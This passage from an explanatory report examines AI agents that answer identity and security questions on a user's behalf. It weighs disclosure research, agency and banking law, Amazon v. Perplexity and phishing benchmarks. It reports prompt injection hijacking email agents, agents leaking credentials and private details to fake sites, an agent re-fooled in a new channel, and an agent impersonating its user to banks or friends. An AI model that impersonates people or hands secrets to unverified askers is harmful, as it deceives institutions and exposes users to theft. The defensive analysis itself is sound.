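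Collins's *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds* describes six University of Kent studies with nearly 4,000 UK participants. Participants thought worse of people who used AI for love letters, apologies and wedding vows, even when the users were open about it, but minded far less about recipes and schedules. In an Ohio State University study of 208 adults, described in VICE's *Your friends will hate you if you use AI to write texts*, participants thought less of a fictional friend who had used AI only to edit a reply.

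Real couples seem more divided. *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (2026) analyses online posts in which some partners were reassured that the sender had tried to get the words right, while others felt betrayed. One couple who kept arguing about chores turned on ChatGPT's voice mode together, so both knew who was speaking, and had it explain each side to the other. The woman found it "weirdly helpful".

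There is some evidence that people can benefit from not knowing they are talking to an AI. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had 492 participants take part in text conversations designed to build friendship quickly. In emotional conversations, the AI's replies created more closeness than human replies, but only when the researchers had labelled them as human. The closeness therefore depended on a false belief about who was replying. The friend in case B is trying to check that same belief, which is a problem for any user who might conclude from the study that an undetected agent makes a better friend than they do.

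None of these experiments had an agent pass an identity check set by a friend. Most of the scenarios involve a sender who chose to send a particular message with AI's help, and several are imaginary. People would probably react worse to learning that a machine had said yes when they asked whether their friend was there, but nobody has tested this.

The findings also give users a selfish reason not to say that an AI is writing for them, since they lose goodwill if they disclose it and people who aren't told rarely suspect it. This makes the direct question especially important, because it is one of the few protections a suspicious friend has. An agent that answers it as the user removes that protection.

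### Small undisclosed replies

Wellyanto and colleagues think that agents imitating a person should generally disclose that an AI is involved and get consent, but they allow undisclosed impersonation in "narrowly acceptable, low-stakes scenarios", which they don't specify. Confirming a time, sending an address or thanking someone for a reminder might qualify. Few people would want a notice on every message like "See you at seven", and the Kent studies suggest that people don't much mind help with schedules.

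One participant in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) saw no need to disclose AI help that resembled a friend's advice. That reasonably defends a user who asks for advice and then writes the message. It doesn't cover an agent that conducts the conversation alone, because a friend who gives advice doesn't usually answer as the user.

The agent may also misjudge what is at stake. "Are you home?" is a trivial question when someone is dropping off a book, but not when they are deciding whether to come round because the user sounded desperate last night. An agent that has read the earlier messages may notice the difference, but it can't know about a conversation that happened in person. If there is any sign that the person asking is worried, the agent should leave the reply to the user.

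Small replies can also mislead a friend when there are many of them. If an agent sends an old friend a cheerful line every week for a year, the friend believes that they have kept in touch with the user, but the user may not remember any of the messages when they meet.

The user can prevent most of these problems by telling friends once that an agent handles their scheduling and may send short replies. Friends can then object, or ask for the user when something matters. Telling them doesn't entitle the agent to answer the birthday question, because a friend who knows that an agent sometimes replies has more reason to ask who is writing.

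## Whether the user's permission is enough in law and contract

A bank that feels misled by an agent has more recourse than a friend would, because it can close the account, refuse to cover a loss or report a crime. The user in case A has given the agent permission, but no court appears to have decided whether that permission lets an AI agent answer a bank's security question. The answer has to be inferred from older rules and a recent dispute over a shopping website.

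### What a person can do through an agent

American courts often consult the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a 2006 summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and lawyers. Under its general rule, people can do through an agent almost anything they could lawfully do themselves, such as selling a house, settling a debt or disputing a hotel charge. What the agent does with their authority binds them.

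The exception is for acts a person must perform themselves. Nobody can send a friend to vote or testify under oath in their place. A contract can also require someone to perform an act personally. When an act can't be delegated, an agent's performance doesn't count as the principal's, even if the principal asked for it.

A customer can easily have an agent dispute a charge, but may not be able to delegate the identity check. If the account agreement requires the customer to answer security questions personally, a correct answer from the agent doesn't meet that requirement. If the agreement only requires callers to give the right details, the customer has a better case that the agent was allowed to answer.

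Defenders of silent answering might also point to the rule on imputed knowledge. If a house buyer's agent learns that the roof leaks, the law generally treats the buyer as knowing it too, because the fact matters to the agent's work. By the same reasoning, if the AI agent knows which hotel it was, so does the customer, and the customer has passed the test.

This argument stretches the imputation rule too far. Imputation mostly protects the other party, because it stops people from escaping responsibility by leaving awkward facts to their agents. It doesn't give anyone actual knowledge, just as hiring a French interpreter doesn't enable someone to pass a French exam. The bank also uses the answer as evidence of who is on the phone, and a rule about what the customer legally knows can't change who that is.

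### Whether an AI system can be an agent in law

Under the Restatement, agency is a relationship between two persons who both consent to it. A person can be a human, a company or another body that can have rights and duties. A computer program is none of these, and a comment in the Restatement describes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". State laws on electronic contracts use the term "electronic agent", but there the term means an automated tool, and under those laws the tool can bind its user to a contract that no human reviewed.

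The company that runs the AI could be the user's legal agent, because the law treats a company as a person. A firm that agrees to negotiate a customer's debts may well be the customer's agent, but an assistant installed on someone's own laptop looks more like a tool.

The best legal argument for silent answering is that the AI is a tool. A customer who can't speak may type into a speech synthesiser, and when the bank asks "Am I speaking to Dana Reed?", the synthesiser's "yes" is true. If an AI agent is a more capable synthesiser, perhaps Dana is also the caller in case A.

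But the person at the synthesiser hears the question and chooses the reply, while Dana may be asleep when the agent answers. Calling the agent a tool helps settle who is responsible for what it does, but not whether the employee is right to think that Dana is listening. It could also leave Dana worse off, since a court might treat the agent's "yes" as Dana's own statement. Fraud generally requires knowledge of the deception, though, and a user who never told the agent to pose as them may not have known about it.

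### Amazon v. Perplexity

A court has since decided an important appeal on the basis that an AI agent is a tool. Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025 over Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop inside a customer's Amazon account. Amazon complained that the assistant was disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser, so the dispute was partly about software that Amazon couldn't recognise even though a customer had authorised it.

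In a letter sent four days before it sued, Amazon (2025) wrote that Perplexity had once agreed to keep AI agents out of Amazon's store until the two sides reached terms, but had later abandoned that agreement. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports the complaint's claim that Amazon had then put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and that within 24 hours Perplexity had released a version of Comet that got past it.

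Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. To win under the CFAA, it had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or exceeded its authorisation, and obtained information. Amazon also had to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

The trial court sided with Amazon in March 2026 and ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out while the case continued. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), the court found that Amazon hadn't authorised the access, regardless of what its customers had allowed. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had set a precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) by holding that a platform could shut out a company even though users had willingly given that company their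 passwords, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains.

The Ninth Circuit lifted the order on 4 August 2026, in an opinion by Judge Milan Smith (case number 26-1444). Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, sets out how the court understood the technology:

1. The customer's own browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
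2. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back instructions for navigating the site.
4. The assistant carries them out in the customer's browser.

On this account, Perplexity's servers never connect to Amazon's. The CFAA punishes "whoever" gains access, which the judges read to mean a person. They held that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it was the customer who accessed Amazon, with the assistant's help.

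The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could turn ordinary users of AI agents into criminals (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). They applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real doubt about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. Amazon asked the court to reconsider, but it refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

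### What the ruling leaves open

The decision leaves open whether a user's permission overrides a company's refusal. The judges found that Perplexity wasn't the one accessing Amazon's computers, so they didn't need to decide whose permission counted.

The judges also limited their ruling, writing, as McCarthy quotes them, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, including for torts, which are civil wrongs that people can sue over. Deceiving someone in a way that harms them can be a tort, and the judges didn't address an agent that tells an employee it is the customer.

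A footnote preserves Amazon's right to control access through its contracts with customers. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's post, suggests that Amazon might have a claim against customers instead of Perplexity if the customers are the ones accessing the site. He also thinks an AI company could become the responsible party by doing enough of the work itself, but he calls the threshold an "undefined and currently invisible line".

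An agent that makes phone calls may be closer to that line than Comet, because it often runs on its maker's servers, which place the call. But talking to a bank employee isn't obviously "accessing a computer", and a single disputed hotel bill is unlikely to cause $5,000 of loss. So hacking law is probably not the main danger in case A.

Amazon has meanwhile turned to contract. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint in September accusing Perplexity of falsely telling the appeals court that its servers did not connect directly to Amazon's. If they did, much of the reasoning in the August ruling would no longer fit the facts.

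Amazon also blocked Muse, a new assistant from Meta. Customers who sent Muse to shop saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was breaching conditions they had agreed to. One of Amazon's complaints is that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing. An Amazon spokesperson compared such agents to food delivery apps, which Amazon thinks should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

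The user's permission has been a fairly successful defense against hacking claims, but it doesn't release the user from a contract. A bank has a contract with every customer, and a more specific law covers deceiving bank staff.

### The ban on obtaining bank records by false pretences

In 1999 Congress made it illegal to trick a bank into handing over customers' records, in response to people who phoned banks posing as customers and sold what they learned. The ban, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, forbids any person to obtain or attempt to obtain "customer information of a financial institution relating to another person" by making a false, fictitious or fraudulent statement or representation to the bank's staff.

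In case A, the agent will probably also receive information from the bank's employee, such as the date of the charge or the balance on the card. Whether that breaks the law depends on who has obtained the information. If the agent is only Dana's tool, Dana has obtained Dana's own records, which don't relate to "another person". If a court regards the company running the agent as the caller, the company has obtained records that relate to another person, Dana. The company faces more legal risk if it keeps a recording or transcript of the call, because it then holds the bank's information itself.

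What the agent said also matters. The answer "Lisbon" is true, so a prosecutor would have to argue that giving it falsely represented who was calling. The statement "Yes, this is Dana Reed" would be much easier to prosecute.

The law has exceptions for police work, banks testing their own security, insurance investigations, certain public records and the collection of child support under a court order, but none for deception the customer agreed to.

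The U.S. Code defines a customer of a bank to include an "authorized representative", so Congress evidently expected people to deal with banks through others. A defender of silent answering could cite this definition, but representatives can deal with banks honestly, and nothing in the definition permits them to claim to be the person they represent.

The better argument from consent is that Congress wanted to protect customers from impostors, and a customer who sent the caller isn't a victim. That would probably matter a lot to a prosecutor deciding whether to bring a case. It is less certain to work as a defence in court, because the law's wording concerns false statements to the bank and includes nothing about what the customer wanted.

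The law also forbids asking someone to get customer information when you know they will use a false statement to do it. Read literally, this seems to cover a mother who asks her daughter to call the bank and pretend to be her. It is hard to imagine a prosecutor taking that case, but it shows that the customer's permission doesn't automatically make the call legal.

A knowing and intentional violation carries up to five years in prison. The maximum is ten years if the offender was also breaking another federal law, or if the violation was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year. The $100,000 condition is unlikely to apply to one customer disputing one charge, but it might apply to a company whose agents pose as thousands of customers.

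Other fraud laws could also apply, and the user's right to the refund may not be a complete defence. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that lying to get someone into a transaction can be federal fraud even if the liar didn't mean to cost them money. The lie must still be material, meaning it could affect the other side's decision. A bank that refuses to discuss accounts with anyone but the customer could easily show that.

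Consent matters much more in case B. California's law against online impersonation, for example, applies only to impersonation done without the impersonated person's consent and in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud somebody. A user who lets an agent answer the birthday question has consented, and presumably isn't trying to harm the friend in the law's sense. The friend probably has no legal claim, though they may have a serious grievance.

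### Banks' terms and agents they haven't vetted

CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (23 October 2026) describes Axios reporting that some of the largest US banks had detected agents they hadn't approved inside customers' online accounts. Madison Mills, the Axios reporter, told CBS that in many cases customers had given an agent their username and password, which breaches the bank's terms of service.

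The agent in case A needs only the answers to the security questions, not the password, but that may not help the user much. Account agreements commonly require customers to keep their security details to themselves, and a bank could argue that a pet's name is one of them. That argument is harder to make about the hotel's name, because people at the hotel know it too.

A breach of these terms isn't a crime. The bank would usually respond by blocking the agent, suspending online access or closing the account. A customer could sue over an unfair closure, but they would already have admitted that the agent had posed as them.

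Some firms prefer to allow agents under certain conditions. American Banker describes accounts for AI agents at Robinhood, a US brokerage, that keep the agent's money separate, limit what it can do and include a switch to shut it off. The customer still bears the risk. American Banker also reports advice that banks should send all agents through one controlled "choke point" until regulators set rules.

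Firms can't always put all the risk on their customers, though, since US law partly fixes who bears the loss on ordinary bank accounts.

### Who bears the loss after a customer has shared access

Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic payments from bank accounts, protects customers against unauthorised transfers. If a thief steals a debit card and the customer reports it within two business days of finding out, the customer loses at most $50. The limit rises to $500 for a slower report, and customers who don't report a fraudulent transfer on their statement within 60 days can lose whatever the thief takes after that.

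Carelessness doesn't raise these limits. A customer who writes the PIN on the card keeps the same protection, and a bank can't remove it through its terms. If the bank says the customer authorised a transfer, it has to prove that.

The protection is much weaker once a customer has given someone access. Under Regulation E, a transfer isn't unauthorised if the customer gave the person who made it the card, code or other means of access, unless the customer has told the bank that this person is no longer allowed to use it. A man who lends his brother a debit card to withdraw $50 generally bears the loss if the brother takes $500.

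This rule wasn't written for software, and it fits some cases better than others:

- *The agent makes a mistake.* It pays the wrong hotel, or pays twice. The customer furnished the access, or made the transfer with their own tool, and will probably bear the loss unless the agent's maker or the hotel pays it back.
- *A thief hijacks the agent.* Prompt injection makes it send money to a stranger. The customer gave access to the agent and not the thief, and official guidance treats access that a thief obtains by fraud as unauthorised. The bank can answer that the customer handed over the password willingly. Nobody can be confident how this would come out.
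- *A thief uses their own agent.* It has broken into the customer's mailbox and answers the bank's questions. The customer furnished nothing to the thief and should keep the usual protection.

A user whose agent has often impersonated them could struggle to show which of these happened. The bank would have recordings of several calls in which a synthetic voice answered correctly, all accepted by the customer as genuine, and of one more that emptied the account. The law still puts the burden of proof on the bank, but the earlier calls would help the bank's case.

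Separate rules for credit cards limit the customer's liability for unauthorised use to $50. This limit also doesn't cover charges by someone the customer authorised. Neither set of rules makes the customer pay for a bad charge merely because an agent phoned to complain about it, so the danger in case A is what else the agent could do with the access.

Under the official commentary to Regulation E, someone acting for a customer can report a lost or stolen card, for example when the customer is in hospital. The bank may ask that person for documents showing that they represent the customer. An AI agent that discloses it is acting for its user is in a similar position, although the commentary was written with human helpers in mind.

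The question of losses has come up in Washington but has not been answered. The Bank Policy Institute's *AI Agents Raise New Questions Around Liability* quotes an exchange in Congress about whether there is enough "legal certainty" for payments that go wrong because an agent did something unauthorised. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner urged the Treasury to bring industry and others together to clarify the rules for agents in finance, according to his office's *Ahead of Hearing with Secretary Bessent, Warner Encourages Treasury to Better Understand* (2026).

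### Whether banks are protecting customers or deposits

Banks have another reason to dislike agents. Many people leave money in accounts that pay little or no interest, and banks earn much of their income by lending it out at higher rates. In *The AI prompt that could wipe out banks' net interest income*, Abbott, an executive at the consulting firm Accenture, expects that customers will soon be able to ask an agent to get the best return on their idle cash. Abbott regards this as a direct threat to banks' income.

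Critics can therefore argue that banks ban agents to keep deposits and use security as a pretext. That suspicion is reasonable, particularly since banks earlier resisted budgeting apps. But the security risk is also real, because an agent with a customer's full password can empty the account. The public also has an interest in stable deposits. US regulators have long been wary of brokered deposits, which middlemen place wherever rates are best, because these deposits can leave a weak bank quickly.

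A bank could answer the critics by allowing agents that can dispute a charge but not move money, since these don't threaten deposits. If it refused even those agents, it would need a reason other than protecting deposits.

### Senator Warner's bill

Shortly after the June letter, Warner (2026) proposed a draft law, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, that would give users of large online platforms the right to appoint an agent to manage their account "on the same terms as a user". A platform is large if it has more than 50 million US customers or subscribers. The draft includes personal finance services, so it could apply to the biggest banks but not most others.

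The right has conditions. The agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. The FTC would make rules so that platforms could verify each request and users could easily withdraw permission. A platform could refuse agents whose providers hadn't registered, agents that repeatedly helped with fraud, and agents whose users had withdrawn permission. It could also set reasonable security standards and refuse agents that didn't meet them, but it would have to report each of these refusals to the FTC, and the provider could appeal.

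Under the draft, agents would owe their users duties that include taking reasonable care, keeping records of their actions and avoiding foreseeable harm. Users couldn't waive these duties. An agent that posed as its user and got the user's account closed as a result might well have caused foreseeable harm, though this example isn't in the draft.

Warner introduced the bill in the Senate on 21 July as S. 5051, and it is now with the Commerce Committee. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a US law firm, points out that the bill envisages a separate "door" for agents and doesn't address agents that control the user's browser and act "as" the user. The bill is therefore a poor precedent for silent answering. It would help a declared agent at a large bank's website, but an agent talking to an employee by phone isn't using the kind of interface it describes.

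The firm also notes two large gaps. The bill doesn't settle when an AI agent can legally bind its user, or how to divide losses among the user, the seller, the platform and the agent's provider when an agent exceeds its permission. A bank would most want these questions answered before giving agents access.

### How the UK divides the loss

British law partly settles the second question for payment companies. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to bear up to £35 of the loss, or all of it if they acted fraudulently or were grossly negligent with their security details.

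When an unauthorised payment goes through a regulated company that starts payments for customers, the bank still refunds the customer first, so the customer doesn't have to wait for the two businesses to settle who was at fault. If the company was at fault, it must then compensate the bank.

This rule would cover an AI agent's maker only if it were a regulated payment company, and a phone call about a hotel charge isn't a payment. Even so, the rule shows that the law can protect customers who give software access to their accounts, and can do so without making the bank pay for the software's faults. That protection depends on the bank and the regulator knowing who runs the software.

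British fraud law covers true but misleading answers more explicitly than the American ban does. Under the Fraud Act 2006, a false representation can be implied, so a true answer such as "Lisbon" could qualify. But the offence also requires dishonesty and an intention to make a gain or cause a loss. A customer seeking a refund they honestly believed they were owed would have a respectable defence, stronger than that of a company that built its agents to fool banks.

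### What each side risks in case A

The user may be able to avoid the phone call and its security questions by sending a letter. For a credit card, full legal protection against billing errors depends on written notice, generally within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge. The agent can draft that letter for the user to send.

If the agent does phone the bank, the bank has its own obligations. In *Securing digital financial assets from AI-driven fraud, a shared mission*, written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Qasim writes that banks must authenticate customers and safeguard their accounts. An employee who accepts a pet's name from an unknown agent as proof of identity may fall short of that, even if the agent's user is honest.

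The table assumes a US bank, a real dispute and a user who asked for the call.

| Response | What the user risks | What the agent's maker risks | What the bank risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent answering | A closed account, a harder argument over later losses, and a small risk of prosecution | The most serious legal exposure, especially if the agent claims to be the customer or the maker keeps the bank's information | Giving records to a caller it hasn't identified, and mistaking a thief's agent for the customer's |
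| Disclosure with an answer | A refusal, or a breach of terms on keeping security details private | Claims over mistakes or leaked answers, but little risk over deception | Relying on weak evidence, though it knows what it is relying on |
| Disclosure without an answer, with a credential or app prompt | A refusal or delay, and responsibility for what they approved | Claims if the agent goes beyond its permission | The cost of building the check, and losses if the check fails |
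| Handover | Missing the call, or giving the answer to a fraudster | Claims if it records an answer it promised not to hear | Mistaking a cloned voice for the customer |
| Refusal | A missed deadline if they never follow up | An unhappy customer | A complaint about poor access, but no new security risk |

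## Whether the agent can tell an honest check from an attempt to steal the answer

When the agent in case A dials the number printed on the user's card, it can be fairly sure it has reached the bank. But an agent that handles its user's mail also gets identity questions from people it never contacted. Some of them are thieves who want to use the answers at the real bank, and an agent that readily answers such questions helps them do so.

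### A fake email from the bank

Suppose the agent phones the bank on Monday about the hotel charge. On Wednesday the user gets an email from someone who claims to work on the bank's disputes team. The sender asks for the name of the user's first pet and the hotel they paid for in March, to confirm their identity. A thief could have guessed that both questions would seem plausible, since many people stay in hotels and some have a dispute open. If the agent replies with the answers, the thief can phone the real bank and use them to pass its identity check.

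The agent can check who started the contact. It can see from its records that it phoned the bank on Monday and that this email came unprompted. An unprompted email is a reason to be careful but doesn't prove fraud, because a real bank might well write about an open dispute.

The agent can also check the address, but this is less reliable than it sounds. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 synthetic emails, half of them phishing, under ten sets of standing instructions. Instructions to compare the sender's domain with the domain of the links caught up to 93.7% of the phishing while blocking 3.8% of the genuine mail, but they lost up to half their effect when the attacker owned a domain that matched the links. A match shows only that the sender and the website belong together. To check whether they belong to the bank, the agent needs the bank's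 address from somewhere the sender doesn't control, such as the card or an old statement.

The agent can rely less on whether the question fits the task. A pet's name has nothing to do with a hotel charge, which looks suspicious, but honest identity checks also use unrelated questions. A thief can also make a question seem like part of the task. In *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026), agents missed phishing emails that posed as part of ongoing work more often than they missed urgent ones. The Wednesday email refers to a dispute that the agent itself opened, so it resembles the emails that agents missed more often.

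The agent could ask the sender for the exact amount of the disputed charge, which the bank knows and most thieves don't. This works only if the agent has a reliable record to check the answer against. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026), Qwen and Mistral models wrote quizzes for a person claiming to be their developer, decided for themselves what a good answer would contain, and declared the person verified. Neither model granted any extra access afterwards, but a mail agent that believed it had verified the bank might well reveal the pet's name.

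Agents can also forget what they have already worked out. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent on the chat service Discord that refused someone using its owner's display name, because the account number was different. When the same person tried again in a new channel, the agent accepted the name and began preparing to shut down the system.

None of these checks is as good as ignoring the email and ringing the number on the card to ask whether the bank needs anything.

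### How often agents give information to thieves

*CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in situations much like the Wednesday email. Each agent received invented passwords and personal records for 15 fictional services, including banks, and could use genuine and fake websites in a sandbox. In 512 scenarios, the user supplied a link and asked the agent to log in. In another 256, the user asked it only to sort the inbox, which contained either a phishing message or a genuine one from a service. Half the scenarios in each set involved a fake website or message. Ahmed and colleagues ran each set three times and counted what the agents submitted rather than what they reported doing.

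| Model | Gave information to a fake site: asked to log in | Gave information to a fake site: asked to sort inbox | Left a genuine request undone: asked to log in | Left a genuine request undone: asked to sort inbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | 1.8% | 13.7% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | 1.8% | 6.6% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 9.4% | 0.1% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8% | 14.1% | 12.5% | 43.8% |
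| GPT-5.6-luna | 49.9% | 20.3% | 9.4% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | 40.1% | 2.7% | 44.3% |

The seventh model, the small and fairly old Llama-3.1-8B, gave information to 76.7% of the fake sites when the user had asked it to log in.

The rates for requested logins are somewhat inflated because one of the eight kinds of fake was a page at the right address without encryption, which nearly every model fell for most of the time. Someone on the network could read what the agent sends, but the page doesn't belong to a thief. Without those cases, the rate drops to about 10% for Sonnet 5 and about 23% for Opus 4.8.

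Some sites followed a fake login with a verification page, which is more relevant to security questions. Agents that had already entered the password also entered identity and financial details there.

The seemingly poor results in the last column may not count against the agents. A user who asks for a tidy inbox hasn't asked the agent to log in anywhere, and many users would be glad that it didn't.

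Agents that recognise old phishing emails can still miss new ones. All six agents in the main experiment by Tan and colleagues, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, recognised every phishing email drawn from public collections. When the researchers used emails adapted to the agents' weaknesses, the agents failed to recognise them in 51 of 180 evaluations and complied with the request in 21. Sonnet 5 still caught them all. Among nine further agents, four recognised fewer than 10% of the emails from the most general version of the attack and complied with more than 45%. The batches were small, and the agents only chose actions and drafted replies, so nothing was sent.

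A thief who uses prompt injection may not need to ask an identity question, because a hijacked agent can search the mailbox and send out what it finds. Refusing every identity question therefore doesn't make an agent any safer from this attack. In *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, Wu, Nan and colleagues (2025) hijacked email agents in 73.5% of 480 controlled trials, compared with 4.6–8.1% for older attacks, and succeeded against all 63 real email applications they tested.

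*Phishing the agent* (Kirk and Daly, 2026) describes an agent that supplied a test Gmail account's refresh token, which lets software keep its access without the password, and then immediately warned that the user should revoke it. In another demonstration, an agent running on a model without the usual safety training put its whole store of passwords into the email field of a pie shop's enquiry form. These are single episodes with no failure rates, and Kirk and Daly work for Okta, which has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells systems for managing logins and permissions. The Gmail case does show that an agent can recognise a risk and still act too soon.

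### Information that belongs in one setting and not another

Agents give private information not only to fake banks but also to honest people who shouldn't have it. Researchers usually judge such disclosures by contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, under which information should flow according to the norms of the setting where someone shared it. Those norms depend on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the kind of information and the terms on which it is passed on. A patient expects a doctor to tell a specialist about an illness, but not to tell the patient's employer.

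In case A, the agent can properly give the bank the hotel's name, because the user asked the bank to look into that charge. Whether it can share the pet's name is less clear. The user gave the bank that name for identity checks, but the agent found it in a message to the user's sister, who wouldn't expect it to be repeated in a phone call about a hotel. The agent should give neither fact to the sender of the Wednesday email. The theory produces that result only if the agent knows who the recipient is, and the thief is lying about that.

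*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that scholars also disagree about whether to revise, supplement or replace the theory for AI agents. The dispute arises because one instruction can send an agent through several settings at once, and some of them have no settled norms yet. Bank calls made by software are plausibly one such setting.

*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent test of whether agents respect such norms. It tested 12 agents, built from eight models and four software frameworks, on 936 office tasks across 11 applications such as Gmail, Slack and Booking. Nobody attacked the agents. In one task, a recruiter asked for an update on a job candidate, and the agent sent the hiring manager the candidate's background check as well.

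Claude Opus 5 did best, leaking protected information in 32.5% of tasks when it ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. It leaked in 43.6% of tasks in another framework, OpenClaw. GPT-6 Astra leaked in 36.9% or 45.0% of tasks, depending on the framework, and Gemini 3.8 Flash leaked in 94.4%. Every agent completed more than 93% of its tasks, so task completion is a poor indicator of whether an agent protects private information. When the researchers ran each task five times, the share with at least one leak rose by 4 to 19 percentage points.

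These rates are far higher than users should expect in daily life, because Guo, Chen and colleagues kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked information and worded the instructions to make oversharing tempting. The rates are more useful for comparing kinds of information. On average, agents leaked 17.1% of protected credit-card details and 29.4% of US social security numbers, but 76.5% of booking details, such as the hotel in case A, and 84.7% of personal preferences. Agents seem to have learned to guard numbers that are widely known to be secret, but banks build their questions from the ordinary facts that agents guard least.

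### What people accept an agent disclosing

Users might not mind this if they were happy for agents to share such facts. In August 2025, Guo, Xu and colleagues asked 169 US adults to judge messages in 60 scenarios that involved private information (*It's My Agent, Not Me*, 2026). Each participant saw ten scenarios and judged all ten as the sender, the recipient or the person the information was about. For some participants, the sender wrote the message, and for others, the sender's AI assistant sent it automatically. Each scenario had nine versions, which combined three levels of detail with three levels of identification, from "a friend of mine" to a name. Participants accepted or rejected each version, giving 1,650 sets of answers.

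Using an AI did not significantly change how much people accepted overall, but it made them warier of messages that identified someone. With an AI, naming the person instead of leaving them anonymous cut the odds of acceptance by an extra factor of about 2.7 for senders' own information and about 1.7 for other people's (interactions of −0.99 and −0.54 on the log-odds scale).

In an exploratory analysis, senders' acceptance of an AI naming them fell by about 24 percentage points for messages with little or moderate detail. Recipients' acceptance of named messages fell by 28 to 30 points when the information was the sender's own, and by 13 to 15 points when it was someone else's. But recipients' acceptance of more detail from an AI rose by 14 to 16 points if the message was about a third person and kept them anonymous.

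An answer to a security question can't be anonymous, because its purpose is to identify the user. So the study gives some reason to think people would want a say before an agent answers one. The evidence is indirect, since the scenarios were imaginary messages between people, chosen because they broke privacy norms, and none was an identity check.

The study also counts against relying on a single permission given in advance. The same person's judgments matched across scenarios only 64% of the time, and two people judging the same scenario in the same role agreed 59% of the time. Letting the agent tell the bank the name of a hotel doesn't mean the user has agreed to let it share their pet's name.

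### Answering only in exchanges the user began

A simple rule would have the agent answer identity questions only when the user, or the agent on the user's instructions, started the conversation. This would stop it from replying to the Wednesday email. But in the login scenarios of Ahmed and colleagues, the user started the task and the agents still gave information to fake sites because the link was false. The rule must therefore also require that the agent got the number or address from a trustworthy source.

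Ahmed and colleagues tested several ways of making agents more careful. The table gives some of the results, including how often the added caution led the agent to leave genuine requests undone.

| Safeguard | Model | Gave information to a fake site | Left a genuine request undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the site with the known official address | GPT-5-mini | 71.9% → 22.4% | 25.0% → 1.6% |
| Compare the site with the known official address | Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.9% → 12.0% | 18.8% → 0% |
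| User asks the agent to be cautious | GPT-5-mini | 59.9% → 9.4% | 0% → 46.9% |
| Policy of releasing data only to official sites, while sorting the inbox | GPT-5.6-luna | 43.8% → 12.5% | 87.5% → 40.6% |
| Policy of releasing data only to official sites, while sorting the inbox | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 16.7% → 6.2% | 31.2% → 87.5% |

Giving the agent the official address and telling it to compare that with the site's address helped with both problems, because it could then recognise genuine sites as well as fake ones. Telling it to be cautious mostly made it do less.

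An agent that spots a fake should ideally contact the real organisation. Ahmed and colleagues tested this in 672 scenarios in which the phishing message concerned a real pending matter and the agent had the genuine address in its records. The best model, GPT-5-mini, reached the genuine site without a leak in only 27.7%. It succeeded in 38.1% of the scenarios where it had the full web address, and in 17.3% of those where it had to find the organisation's domain in an earlier email. The agent should therefore be able to find a bank's phone number immediately.

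Claude Opus 4.8 never leaked in these scenarios, but it never reached the genuine site either, which the benchmark counts as failing to complete the task. Opus did raise the matter in 722 of the full set of 768 scenarios, though. For a security question, that is close to the right result because it leaves the decision with the user.

Under this rule, a bank that really did write on Wednesday has to wait for the agent or the user to ring back. That delay matters little for a disputed hotel bill.

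### Giving the least detail that will do

If the bank asks for the hotel's name, the agent should give only the name, not the whole receipt with its dates, home address and card digits. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 agents for this kind of restraint in 117 everyday scenarios designed to prompt oversharing. Twelve of the agents shared information they should have withheld in more than half of the scenarios.

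They then tried three sets of instructions on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The first was to read only what the task required, the second was a short checklist, and the third was to state, before writing, who the recipient was and what would be appropriate for them. The leak rate in attempted tasks fell from 51.7% to between 15.8% and 19.0%, and task success rose by 16 to 23 points. A separate filter that removed sensitive details after the agent had written its message cut task success from about 63% to 22.5%. The filter had no information about what the task required, so it deleted details that the recipient was supposed to get.

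Giving less detail protects the details around the answer but not the answer itself. If the agent replies with only "Lisbon", a thief who wanted just the city still gets it.

### Keeping the answers out of reach

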